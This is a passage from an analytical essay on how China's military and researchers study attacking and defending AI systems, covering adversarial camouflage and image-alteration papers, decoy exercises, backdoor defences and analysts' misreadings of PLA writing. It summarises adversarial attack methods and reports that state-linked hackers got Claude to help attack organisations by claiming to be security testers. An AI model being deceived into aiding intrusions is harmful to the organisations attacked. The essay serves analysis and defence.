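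*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most openly military paper, presents a program that designs clothing patterns to hide people from automatic detection, which it describes as important in military scenarios. Most of the researchers are at Huazhong University of Science and Technology. Their program matches patterns to military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow. They printed one pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone. In digital tests, a pattern designed against one detector hid people from it 93 per cent of the time. A pattern designed against another detector, YOLOv8, succeeded only 14 per cent of the time against its successor, YOLOv9. An opponent could therefore force an army to print new uniforms by updating its detection software.

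The researchers also designed the patterns for cameras between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal. Those angles suit a drone flying low some distance away, but a drone directly overhead would see mostly the wearer's head and shoulders.

In *GeoThreat* (2026), Fu, Bai and colleagues from Hong Kong Baptist University and Northwestern Polytechnical University attacked models that describe satellite images in words. They altered an image to make the model describe a different scene of their choosing, rather than to hide an object. The attack worked on commercial models whose internal workings they couldn't see. An intelligence analyst who relied on such a description could get a detailed but completely false account. The researchers changed the image file, however, so a real attacker would have to reach the file after the satellite took the picture and before the model processed it. Anyone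 with that access could probably do other damage.

Some of this work is useful mainly to people who test AI. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Fudan University, describes an attack on radar-image recognition and reports that some models appear to resist attacks because they rely on the background instead of the vehicle. A model might learn to identify one type of tank by the patch of ground where it always appears in the training images. Altering the tank then has little effect, so the model scores well for robustness, but it would fail to recognize the same tank somewhere else.

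### From the screen to the sea

Researchers at the Academy of Military Science know that these attacks often fail outside the laboratory. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) reviewed 69 papers on attacks that use real objects. They note that printers change a pattern's colours, that lighting, shadow and bending distort it, and that a flat patch works only from certain angles. Projecting light onto an object avoids the printing problem, but daylight can wash out the projection. The survey is more realistic than the articles in *PLA Daily* that list crafted inputs next to jamming as if both were ready for use.

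*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of uncrewed boats, tests printable patches that would fit on a boat's hull. Patches designed with full knowledge of the detector hid the boat from a small model in 6 of 33 images and from a larger one in 8 of 35. A different type of detector, not used to design the patches, failed to detect the boat in only 5 to 8 per cent of cases. Severe glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, so an attacker might do better in bad conditions.

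No patch in the study made a detector label the hostile boat as something harmless. This matters because software that misses a boat in some frames may find it a moment later, but if it confidently reports a fishing boat, the crew may stop looking. The samples are small (6 out of 33 is compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 34 per cent), but they provide no evidence that a printed pattern can reliably disguise one thing as another.

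An older civilian test did produce a dangerous error on a full-sized machine. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put small stickers on a road and made a Tesla's Autopilot steer towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that a driver could take over at any time. The lab had a large advantage over a wartime attacker because it could buy the car and study its software for as long as it liked.

### Research on defence

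Chinese researchers also study how to protect military AI, and some treat adversarial examples purely as a defensive problem. *Application progress of artificial intelligence in military confrontation*, a 2020 review by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, mainly at the University of Science and Technology Beijing, divides the military uses of AI into defence, detection and attack. It discusses adversarial examples only under defence, where resisting them is the first subject. The part on attack covers choosing targets, sharing data and following the battle, but not making an opponent's models fail. However, a table of AI's shortcomings includes the possibility that an enemy might attack or interfere with the program.

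To protect a network, the review recommends adding noise inside it, training it while someone attacks it, and using "defensive distillation", in which a second network learns from the softened answers of a first. Zhang and colleagues report that defensive distillation works well, although the American researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had shown how to defeat it about three years earlier. Chinese specialists in adversarial attacks would have known about that result, but a planner without technical training is likely to read a general review like this one.

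The 2024 paper from the PLA's Army Research Institute, which the RAND review found, goes further by addressing how to evaluate defences against backdoors. An army needs such a method to decide whether a supplier's model is safe to use. Such work is not specific to China. *AutoDetect* (2025) proposes a way to detect poisoned training data in military object detection, and Peng and colleagues recommend the attack in their radar study as a test for defenders.

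Defence and attack are hard to separate in this research, as they are with the commercial testing tools. In the abstract of the Academy's 2022 survey, Wang and colleagues write that making AI systems robust is urgent and requires exploring attacks first. They also write that they hope to help others develop stronger attacks. Both statements are normal in this field.

### Do the papers show intent?

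Authors outside China write about military uses at least as openly. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes adversarial camouflage as both a potential capability for friendly forces and a threat. It offers its patterns as a building block for future decoys but explicitly does not claim that they would hide anything in the real world. *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022) states its military purpose in its title and cites a conference paper on adversarial camouflage for naval vessels from 2019, two years before the Academy's work with a toy car.

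The American government has also funded comparable research. DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, paid for work on defences against deception attacks and on tools for testing those defences. Researchers have to build attacks to test the defences, so GARD isn't evidence that the Pentagon is preparing to deceive other countries' AI.

A paper's stated purpose is also a poor guide. The Academy's 2024 paper justifies its attack by citing the risks to self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, and its 2021 paper says it used cars because traffic surveillance is common in daily life. The clothing paper, from a civilian university, discusses soldiers. PLA researchers writing in English for an international audience have good reasons to choose civilian examples, whatever their employer wants from the work. Civilian researchers may mention defence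 to make their work sound important. Even *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) says that attacks on vehicle detectors have a huge impact on military applications.

The researchers' employer and choice of subject are more informative. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers at the PLA's leading research academy kept working on ways to hide vehicles from detectors, and made their attack more practical by reducing how much they needed to know about the target. An academy that saw no military value in this would probably have moved them to something else. So the papers are decent evidence that part of the PLA considers the subject worth several years of work.

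The papers are much weaker evidence of a plan to use the results. The 2021 study used a civilian car, listed grants from China's general science foundation and a provincial scheme for graduate students, and included a promise to publish its code. Publishing the code would help opponents train their detectors on the pattern, so an army that meant to paint it on its trucks would have had a strong reason to keep it secret.

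PLA papers are difficult to identify. The 2022 survey lists Donghua Wang under both Zhejiang University and the Academy of Military Science, but the 2021 and 2024 papers list only Zhejiang University. A search by the first author's employer would have missed two of these three papers. The newer papers on ships, aircraft and clothing list no PLA institution, but that doesn't rule out military funding or later military use.

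A count of Chinese papers on attacks would be weak evidence of PLA interest, because China produces so much computer-vision research of every kind that many such papers would be expected even if the PLA had no interest in the subject. It would be more useful to compare the share of PLA-affiliated vision papers that concern attacks with the share at civilian universities or Western military laboratories.

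A single paper could also reveal more than any count of papers. If it described tests of a pattern on a full-sized missile launcher, against the radar and infrared sensors of a particular American drone, that would be strong evidence that the PLA was preparing to use the pattern. The PLA would have good reason to keep such tests secret.

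## Exercises, forces and observed operations

An exercise can be better evidence of capability than a technical paper, because soldiers have to set up decoys and an opponent has to look for them. The exercise that foreign analysts connect most directly with attacks on AI took place at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia. T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a US Army paper, describes Zhurihe as China's largest training base and a direct counterpart of the US Army's National Training Center. Visiting PLA units play the Red Force there, and a resident Blue Force imitates a foreign army. Logan's *The Evolution of the PLA's Red-Blue Exercises* (2017) explains that American usage is the reverse, with the red team playing the enemy.

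### The decoy guns at Zhurihe

In Defense One's account, Blue fired on Red's artillery at night and seemed to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers halted the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. The Red commander explained that he had put out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. They fooled Blue's sensors and its AI-assisted targeting, and Blue gave away its own positions by shooting at them.

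Defense One's 2025 article gives no date for the exercise and names no Chinese report as its source. It describes the AI only as "AI-assisted targeting", which could mean anything from a program that draws boxes around vehicles in drone video to one that runs most of the battle. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes a system of the second kind, Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System. In another PLA exercise, that system sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, planned strikes and passed firing information to the guns. If Blue had something similar, a decoy accepted as real at the first step could have been passed to the guns as a target without anyone questioning it. However, no published source connects Norinco's system with the Zhurihe exercise.

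Blue may also have had very little working AI. Popular Science's *Stride 2015* (2015) reports that moderators at Zhurihe that year told Blue where the visiting forces were. If moderators did something similar in this exercise, the decoys fooled Blue only because the moderators ruled that they would have. The exercise would then show that PLA planners expect decoys to work against AI, without testing whether they do. A test would record how many decoys Red put out, how many the software mistook for real targets, and whether human operators did any better.

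The second half of the trick doesn't need AI, because guns reveal their position when they fire, whoever chose the target. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes an exercise in which an American brigade did the same thing with inflatable guns and transmitters that gave off false radio signals. The brigade's opponents attacked the decoys and revealed their own positions.

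### How decoys overwhelm a recogniser

Decoys can work even against good software, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose Red has 40 guns and 120 decoys, and Blue's recognition software marks 90 per cent of the guns and 30 per cent of the decoys as targets. It marks 36 guns and 36 decoys, so half of its targets are false even though it rejected most of the decoys. If Red uses better decoys and the software marks 80 per cent of them, it marks 96 decoys, and only 27 per cent of its targets are real.

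| Decoys put out | Share accepted | Decoys marked | Guns marked | Marked targets that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30% | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| 120 | 80% | 96 | 36 | 27% |
| 320 | 30% | 96 | 36 | 27% |

The last row shows that Red could get the same result with 200 more of the poor decoys. Which option is cheaper depends on how much more each better decoy costs.

If Blue has enough ammunition for 60 targets and chooses among the marked ones at random, it will aim at about 30 real guns in the first case and 16 in the other two. Blue could make its recogniser stricter, so that it accepts, say, 60 per cent of the guns and 10 per cent of the original 120 decoys. Blue then marks 24 guns and 12 decoys, so two thirds of its targets are real, but it misses 16 guns instead of four, and the missed guns can shoot back.

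The same calculation applies to a tired officer using binoculars. But two officers may disagree about whether a gun is real, and their disagreement is a sign that it may be a decoy. Copies of one program would all be fooled by the same decoy, so there would be no such warning.

### Training not to be fooled

Defense One lists several other activities as signs that the PLA is already acting on its ideas about attacking AI. In one of these, in August 2023, an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, and its pilots had to tell them apart. But the pilots were learning to see through an enemy's deception, and Defense One doesn't mention any recognition software in the drill.

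PLA air defence units now treat very low-flying attackers as a priority, and Chinese studies of the problem discuss decoys, false signatures and AI-assisted recognition. A 2024 study proposes a way for unmanned underwater vehicles to ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. In both cases the PLA's own sensors are at risk.

*海空协同破“迷雾”* ("Sea and air cooperate to pierce the 'fog'"), published in *PLA Daily* in August 2026, describes a navy drill in which an aircraft and nearby ships had to work together on an unknown target at sea whose features were in doubt. China has announced an AI upgrade that helps radars distinguish decoy drones from real ones, according to The Defense Post's *China Says New AI Upgrade Allows Radars to Spot, Track Decoy Drones*. The radars quickly analyse a target from several angles, which makes it harder for a decoy to pass as real by flying like a real drone.

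In April 2025, *PLA Daily* recommended adding deception to simulations and holding wargames in which officers practise spotting bad advice from a machine and overriding it. Later commentary said instructors should be able to see when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm, and why. These proposals go further than articles that merely tell commanders to stay in charge. Defense One presents the training as a proposal in one sentence but says in another that leaders "are drilling" their teams this way, without naming a unit that has done it.

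All this is decent evidence that the PLA takes deception seriously and expects opponents to use decoys, but it is much weaker evidence that the PLA is preparing to attack foreign AI.

### Hiding, jamming and shooting

PLA units also practise hiding from drones. Gan Weipeng and Pan Zhicai describe a failure in a brigade of the 75th Group Army in *反无人机训练成为步兵“必修课”* ("Counter-drone training becomes a 'compulsory course' for infantry", *PLA Daily*, November 2026). An infantry battalion heard a drone, scattered under the trees and was shelled almost at once. Video later showed that the drone's thermal camera had picked out every soldier despite his camouflage suit. A review found that such failures were common because units relied too much on traditional camouflage.

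The brigade responded by making counter-drone training compulsory for infantry, mainly with jammers and anti-drone guns, rather than by using better thermal camouflage or false heat sources. In October 2026, state television showed a brigade of the same group army using more powerful weapons. *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment* (Feng, 2026) describes lasers that dazzled a swarm's optics, microwaves that disrupted its formation, and interceptor drones and guns for whatever got through. All of these would work nearly as well against a drone without AI on board as against one with it.

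*练得咋样,用“敌人的眼睛”看一看* ("How good is the training? Look through the 'enemy's eyes'", Wan Ren and colleagues, *PLA Daily*, September 2026) describes a transport unit that came closer to testing what a machine would detect. The unit camouflaged its trucks in less than half the time the standard allows and won first place. But drone footage from a trial run had shown a reflection from a headlamp, a loose edge of canvas and tyre tracks in the mud, and the scoring rules deducted no points for any of them. In the article, soldiers watch the footage themselves. If the unit had run the same footage through recognition software and counted how often the software found the trucks, this would have been a small, inexpensive counter-AI drill.

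*一场无人机唱“主角”的演练* ("A drill with drones in the leading role", September 2026) describes software recognising targets despite an opponent's interference. In the drill, at the Air Force Aviation University, cadets were defending a radar site with small drones when heavy jamming covered the picture with "snow". The cadets changed frequency, and the drones then automatically marked the position, speed and equipment of three enemy columns. The jamming had disrupted the link, and the recognition software worked as soon as the link returned. The report mentions no decoys. The cadets' own "intelligent camouflage system" had trouble because somebody had entered the wrong settings.

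The same drill also used a smoke mixture that blocks visible light, infrared and millimetre-wave radar. In August 2026, HuffPost Greece reported on another PLA exercise with a mobile launcher whose smoke rockets are meant to blind drones and thermal cameras. Smoke is a crude but robust weapon against recognition software, because retraining doesn't help a model whose sensors are blocked. However, an opponent who spots the smoke also learns roughly where to look.

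Several brigades are testing counter-drone measures at once, and analysts in The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) warn that duplicated work could slow progress. The same would probably apply to methods for fooling AI, since a pattern that works for one brigade is useful to the others only if somebody measures the result and passes it on.

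### What exercise reports leave out

Nearly everything foreigners know about these exercises comes from the PLA's own press. Exovera's *PLA Services Articles Published in June 2025* (2025), an American digest of that press, notes that its compilers had still not seen a single mention of the PLA's master chiefs, a system of senior enlisted advisers dating from 2014. If articles on training can leave out something so ordinary for a decade, they could easily leave out a secret tool for attacking AI.

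The press also tends to report successes. Huang reports in *China army exercise puts drone defence capability to the test* that China's state broadcaster announced that one air defence brigade had shot down every drone target in an exercise. The brigade may have been excellent, or the targets may have been easy to hit.

*PLA Daily* admits that some exercises are fake contests. In *练兵应多些“可怕的对手”* ("Training needs more 'frightening opponents'"), published in November 2026, Li Haiyang complains that some units decide the winner at the planning stage. Some weaken Blue when they want to win and strengthen it when they want practice, while both sides follow a script. He calls this "Red against Red". His complaint is a reason for caution about the Zhurihe story, which has a clever Red commander and a surprise ending. But Zhurihe's Blue Force has a record of winning, so a Red victory there is less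 suspicious than it would be elsewhere. In 2014 only one visiting brigade beat it, and that brigade lost half its strength.

A military can also publicise poor results to send a message. RUSI's *The Humble Brag* examines why the PLA publicised a wargame with seemingly disappointing results, in which American forces attacked a Chinese destroyer with ten long-range anti-ship missiles. An account of decoys beating AI might likewise reassure Chinese soldiers or encourage an opponent to distrust its own software.

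Readers also need to know which parts of an exercise were real. A November 2026 *PLA Daily* report describes air force exercises that combine real aircraft with simulated and computer-generated ones. *“虚拟战场”越来越逼真* ("The 'virtual battlefield' is more and more lifelike", *PLA Daily*, October 2026) describes a Rocket Force brigade training against an "intelligent Blue Force" inside a simulator. In the session that Zhang Kejin and colleagues watched, the brigade jammed an approaching drone, the controllers replied that it resisted jamming, and the soldiers had to shoot at it. The simulator gives the brigade a hard opponent, but someone decided that the drone would resist jamming.

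### Who would carry out the attacks

No Chinese military unit has been publicly assigned to attack AI systems. Different forces would carry out such attacks depending on the method. The newest are the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force, which Xi created in April 2024 when he dissolved the Strategic Support Force. Both report directly to the Central Military Commission.

The Cyberspace Force is the most likely to poison data, plant a backdoor or steal a model, because all three normally require breaking into a network. The defence ministry described the force's purpose as defensive, including detecting and countering intrusions, but the force inherited the people who did the PLA's offensive hacking. The Information Support Force builds and runs the networks that connect the rest of the PLA, so it would do more to protect Chinese AI than to attack anyone else's.

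The parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 included an information operations group. Putting such units in a parade shows that the leadership considers them important and wants other countries to know it has them. Spectators can't tell whether the vehicles carry jammers, servers or little equipment at all, or whether any of their software works against an opponent's AI model.

The PLA is readiest for the part of attacking AI systems that its camouflage units would do. *一群“伪装兵”的真情述说* ("Camouflage soldiers tell their story"), a *PLA Daily* feature of August 2026, follows one such unit in an army brigade. The unit works with nets and smoke, and by tradition it leaves first for the annual exercises.

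| Way of attacking AI | Likely force | Practice in the reports above |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys, nets and smoke | Army camouflage units, and most units for themselves | Frequent |
| Jamming, lasers and microwaves | Electronic warfare and air defence units | Frequent, against drones |
| Missile strikes on data centres | Rocket Force and air force | None against this kind of target |
| Poisoned data and backdoors | Cyberspace Force | None |

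One would expect this pattern whether or not the Cyberspace Force is working on poisoned data. An attack on a model is useful only while the model's owner doesn't know about it, so the force would have reason to hide that work, while soldiers can rehearse with smoke in front of a reporter.

### Real operations

There is no well-documented public case of China corrupting or deceiving another military's AI in a real operation. Defense One, which argues that the PLA is already putting its ideas into practice, cites drills and studies but no such attack. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a victim might not notice a backdoor, or might notice it and have good reasons to keep quiet. China has also had little occasion to use decoys in battle, because it isn't fighting a war.

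The Russian army has been seen trying to fool Ukrainian recognition software. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (RNL, 2026), from a laboratory at the University of Texas, reports that Russian vehicles had appeared with vivid zebra stripes by June 2026. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory explains that the stripes make a truck look unlike the pictures the model learned from. He adds that the paint would not work for long, because the other side can retrain its model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Russia also puts mannequins in its trenches, and traces such decoys to the Second World War. The stripes are much better evidence of an attack on AI than the mannequins, because bright stripes make a truck easier for people to see and so would not be used to hide it from them.

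A Chinese truck painted in zebra stripes would be similarly strong evidence of an attempt to fool AI. Decoys alone will always be ambiguous, since armies have many other reasons to use them. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that the US Army is making deception a primary task for its drones, which would be used to deceive both people and machines.

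Discussions of Chinese attacks on AI often include theft, copying and hacking with AI tools as well as sabotage. Sabotage stops an AI system from working properly, while theft and copying leave it working but let someone else benefit from it. When hackers use AI as a tool, their victims may not have any AI systems.

In the best-known theft case, American prosecutors charged Google engineer Linwei Ding in March 2024 with taking confidential files about the computers on which Google trains its AI, while he was secretly working with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He took designs rather than a finished model, and Google's AI kept working normally.

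Companies can copy an AI model's abilities without breaking into its developer's systems. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and it is legitimate when a company does it with its own model.

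Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had got into a few of them. The hackers had to deceive Claude, telling it that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. This gave them experience of manipulating a model, but they wanted Claude to work well, whereas a saboteur would want it to fail.

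Stealing or copying a model can help an attacker prepare to sabotage it. The attacker can search a stolen model for weak spots without its owner noticing, and could use a copy trained on the model's answers as the substitute in a black-box attack. Both methods would help most against a military that builds its decision support on the same commercial model, and would not help much against a recogniser trained on secret radar images.

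## How analysts turn Chinese texts into claims about China

Foreign analysts have used Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie's *PLA Daily* article on counter-AI operations to support different claims. Defense One presents it as part of a "playbook" for attacking an opponent's AI. Morris and colleagues, at the Asia Society, read it as a call to develop strategies for such attacks. Wang and colleagues, at RAND, cite it as evidence of worry that an enemy might attack China's own computing centres and power plants.

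### From two professors to "the PLA"

RAND, Morris and colleagues, and Defense One all describe the same article. RAND's reference list gives Kang and Li's names, the date (20 May 2025) and the column, 智能化战争面面观. Morris and colleagues give the same names, date and title in a note. Defense One omits the names and title, but the month, column and subject match. Goldstein was probably commenting on the article too when he said in the South China Morning Post of 21 May that the PLA had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics".

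Defense One and Morris and colleagues don't quote a complete sentence from Kang and Li, and the RAND paper discusses the article in only one sentence, so the title is a useful check on their readings. It supports Defense One on one point, since an army conducts counter-AI operations against an enemy. But the title's first word, *guanzhu* (关注), means "pay attention to". A writer who asks readers to pay attention to a subject probably thinks they have neglected it, which fits a call for new strategies better than a playbook already in use.

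The RAND reading fits the title worst, but it may accurately report one passage. Only Wang and colleagues mention power plants, so Kang and Li probably wrote more about infrastructure than Defense One's summary suggests.

Defense One gives the most useful account of what Kang and Li propose, but it goes furthest beyond the evidence when it describes what the PLA is doing. The accounts also differ in whom they credit with the idea:

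| Account | Who has the idea | What they are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Professors Kang and Li, of the PLA Army Engineering University | Worrying about attacks on infrastructure |
| Morris and colleagues | "PLA strategists" | Recommending ways to counter an opponent's algorithms |
| Goldstein | The PLA | Moving swiftly towards anti-AI tactics |
| Defense One | The PLA | Teaching troops and assigning work |

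Two professors can recommend something on their own authority, but only the PLA can assign the work.

### AI as an opponent's weak point

Analysts who think China sees AI as a weakness to exploit have more evidence than this one article. PLA authors were discussing attacks on an opponent's AI by 2019, researchers at the Academy of Military Science spent years hiding vehicles from detectors, and army units often practise with decoys.

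Such attacks would also fit the PLA's long-standing approach to the American military. The PLA still models itself on that military, and since the 1990s has concentrated on finding American weaknesses to exploit, according to Wang Pengcheng's *中共人工智慧運用於國防戰力對我防衛作戰影響之研究* ("How the Chinese Communists' military use of AI affects our defensive operations"), a study on the website of Taiwan's defence ministry. If American forces come to depend on AI, one would expect the PLA to look for flaws in that AI.

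This is a good argument that the PLA would want to attack AI, but the published evidence of preparation is mostly about decoys and jamming, which the PLA would practise anyway.

### A cautious PLA

Other analysts think the PLA knows the limits of its own AI. Bresnick noted that many of the Chinese experts' worries, such as wartime communications and whether AI can be trusted, resembled the American military's, though weak testing may be a particular problem for the PLA. In RAND's more recent sample, Chinese military analysts did not see AI as a "silver bullet" for making sense of the battlefield. Some feared that it would make mistakes no human would, and that users might overlook them because such mistakes are hard to imagine.

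Recent issues of *PLA Daily* contain similar warnings. Yang Lan, in *把握好智能化联合作战筹划中的辩证关系* ("Handle the dialectical relationships in intelligentized joint planning well", October 2026), writes that machine intelligence can only be a tool and an assistant, and that people should set the direction and make the decision while machines work through the options in between. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("A closer look at uncertainty in intelligentized command"), which the *People's Daily* website republished in November, warns that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it.

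The warning about hidden uncertainty is better evidence of technical caution than Yang's rule about human decisions. Yang wants commanders to keep "absolute" control of the overall plan, the core decisions and the strategic direction. An officer could want that because he thinks the software is unreliable, or because the Party expects its commanders to stay in charge however good the software becomes. Officers with either reason could write the same sentence in a newspaper, but they would behave differently if AI improved.

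### An overconfident PLA

A third group of analysts thinks China expects too much of AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that the PLA substitutes wargames and predictive models for combat experience. These models don't capture the chaos of a real war. If officers also censor the reports that the models learn from, the models could predict an easy victory over Taiwan.

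The argument is plausible, and Lim later made a more careful version of the point about censored reports. But the article gives no example of the PLA making a decision on a model's advice. Part of its evidence for overreliance is a warning in *PLA Daily* that autonomous decision-making may perform poorly in fast-changing combat, which shows that at least one PLA author had noticed the problem.

The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, an Indian commentary written shortly before India's AI summit of February 2026, finds "inflated expectations" in the PLA. It says PLA authors often treat AI as a shortcut around missing combat experience and immature doctrine, and that this may hide problems in training and in cooperation between the services. Its main example, a *PLA Daily* article about ChatGPT, is weak evidence because the article suggests basic uses such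 as data analysis and decision support. The commentary also describes an internal debate in which the PLA scholar Wang Ronghui argues that people have the initiative and creativity needed to win.

Other PLA texts are better examples of high expectations. Wang and colleagues quote Major General Zeng Haiqing on systems that can "see, understand, learn, and think" and make "instant kills" possible. Other PLA authors propose humanoid robots that carry 3D printers into battle to make spare parts, though they admit the technical obstacles are considerable. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion, and no published results, on using AI to speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

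Zhang and Meng are nearly as confident as Zeng. They expect algorithms to find connections that people can hardly detect and to give commanders a constantly updated "battlefield film". They write that the art of command no longer has to depend on flashes of insight from a few military geniuses, because a system can accumulate and improve it.

In 2022 Takagi warned that America and its allies might have built a Maginot Line for the information age, which the PLA could break through as German tanks had broken through the Ardennes. Three years later he asked whether the PLA overestimated AI, and answered that its writers knew the dangers. An army that overestimates AI can still be dangerous, because a surprise attack based on that mistake could start a war even if the attack failed.

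### How far the positions conflict

An officer can know that AI makes mistakes and still overrate it. Suppose a target recogniser misidentified 5 per cent of targets in peacetime tests but would misidentify 30 per cent against an enemy using decoys. An officer who plans for a 5 per cent error rate in war expects some mistakes but underestimates how many there will be.

Wanting to attack an opponent's AI is also compatible with caution about one's own, since the same knowledge supports both. It is even compatible with overconfidence, if officers expect to deceive others but not to be deceived themselves. Views can also differ within the PLA. An engineer who has watched a model fail may be cautious, while a general who has only seen it demonstrated is enthusiastic.

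The positions do conflict if analysts apply them to the same people and the same decision. A commander can't both follow the software's advice uncritically and check it carefully. Analysts can't tell which he does from what the PLA buys because, as Xu and Yang warned, an army may field unreliable AI for fear of falling behind. They added that AI would leave an opponent so little time to react that each side would be more tempted to strike first.

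Records from exercises would be much better evidence because they could show how often officers overruled the software and how often they were right to. If officers accepted nearly all of its bad advice, the PLA would be overconfident in practice, regardless of what *PLA Daily* printed. PLA commentators have proposed wargames that would show this, but no results are public.

### Treating an author as the whole army

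The most common mistake in reports on Chinese military AI is to present a signed article as the PLA's view or plan. The Washington Times (2019) reported that a military newspaper had "outlined how the People's Liberation Army plans to deploy" AI. The story's source was an article by Li Minghai of the National Defense University, who also wrote one of the broadest definitions of intelligentized warfare.

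The same mistake can make the PLA look timid. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) attributes a warning in *PLA Daily* to the military as a whole and says what the PLA "believes". In June 2026, the headline on Liu's report about AI sycophancy also presented one article as a warning to "China's military", although Liu's text makes the source clear. Someone who read only such headlines might conclude that the PLA planned in 2019 to rely on AI and had become afraid to by 2025.

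*PLA Daily* published Xu and Yang's article as opinion, on its Military Forum page, which carried the label *guandian zhengming* (观点争鸣), roughly "contending views". Analysts can check a claim about what "the PLA" thinks by replacing "the PLA" with the author's name and employer. For example, "Li Minghai of the National Defense University thinks AI will be the key to victory" is accurate, and much less alarming than a report of a PLA plan would be.

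Taken together, signed articles can still be evidence about the PLA as an institution. During the 19 months that Wang and colleagues studied, *PLA Daily* published one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains. This regular coverage suggests that the editors considered the subject important, even if no single author spoke for the PLA.

### Quoting half of an article

Yang's article and Zhang and Meng's appeared in the same newspaper five weeks apart. An analyst who quoted only one of them, even accurately, could describe the PLA as cautious (from Yang) or confident (from Zhang and Meng).

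The problem also arises within a single article. Yang writes that AI's role in joint planning has long since gone beyond that of an external aid, and later calls machine intelligence an assistant. Zhang and Meng promise a fairly complete and accurate picture of the battlefield, then say that uncertainty will increase significantly and that commanders should think in probabilities.

These authors may recommend opposites without being confused. Yang's title refers to "dialectical relationships", meaning pairs of opposites that a planner has to balance. He recommends both wide coverage and concentration on key points, both cooperation with machines and human leadership, and both fixed plans and constant revision. An analyst can quote one half of a pair as if it were the conclusion, so a quotation from this kind of article should include both halves.

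### Mistranslating the question

Translation can create differences that don't exist in Chinese. The column that carried Kang and Li's article has different English names in Defense One, in RAND's reference list and in the notes to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. A reader who doesn't know Chinese could mistake it for three columns and overestimate how much the PLA was publishing.

RAND's English title for the article begins "Focus on Anti-Artificial Intelligence Operations", which sounds like an instruction to concentrate on them. The Chinese verb can mean this, but it is also an ordinary way to say that a subject deserves attention. Morris and colleagues translate the term two ways in one newsletter, which can make the same article sound like two different proposals.

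Chuck de Caro makes a more serious error in his C4ISRNET article on countering Chinese AI. He quotes Xi on "informatization" and adds "(read AI)", but the PLA's word for the stage built on AI is "intelligentization". De Caro then suggests that Xi's hurry to achieve informatization may reveal a bias that the United States could exploit in Chinese AI. Xi also wants faster intelligentization, but de Caro would need to quote him saying so.

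### Interpreting silence

Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles devoted to making AI "politically reliable", although civilian authorities had issued several rules on AI-generated content. They suggest the PLA may assume that any AI it uses already meets political requirements. Or officers may consider the subject too sensitive to discuss in public.

The less likely editors are to allow articles about a risk, the less an analyst can infer from finding none. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that officers worry about the risk, and that an article about it can appear only if they do. If their worry would have a 90 per cent chance of reaching print, finding no article should lower the analyst's estimate to 9 per cent. If censorship cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the estimate should fall only to 47 per cent.

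Political pressure affects what authors write as well as what they leave out. Xi has endorsed intelligentization, so officers can safely praise it. Wang and colleagues note that news and opinion articles emphasize political correctness more than academic studies do, and may omit weaknesses the Party finds inconvenient. Enthusiasm in *PLA Daily* is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than the same enthusiasm in a restricted journal. A specific complaint about bad data or poor training deserves more weight because its author had less to gain.

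### Finding American ideas in Chinese

Some of the ideas analysts find in Chinese writing may have come from the United States. Tangredi's *Sun Tzu Versus AI*, published in the American journal *Proceedings* in May 2021, argued that commercial AI often can't cope with deceptive data. Tangredi wanted the Pentagon to invest in sensors that could handle deception and to rebuild its AI to military standards. Taiwan's defence ministry published a Chinese translation that October, more than three years before Kang and Li's article.

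There is no evidence that Kang or Li read the American article. But it was available in Chinese, and they could have found the central idea there, that an enemy will deceive military AI, along with a quotation from Sun Tzu. An analyst who traced their interest in deception to ancient Chinese strategy would have to explain why an American had also used Sun Tzu to warn the Pentagon.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute makes a similar connection when it compares China's use of AI in cognitive warfare to a chapter of Sun Tzu and calls the doctrine "homegrown". But Naganuma found that the PLA's description of the cognitive domain closely resembles the Pentagon's. The institute also gives a detailed account of how the PLA "defines" AI-driven cognitive warfare, but cites no PLA document for it.

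If an American writes that AI is easy to deceive, a Chinese officer summarises the argument, and an American analyst translates the summary, Chinese and American experts will seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

### Assuming that China thinks as the analyst does

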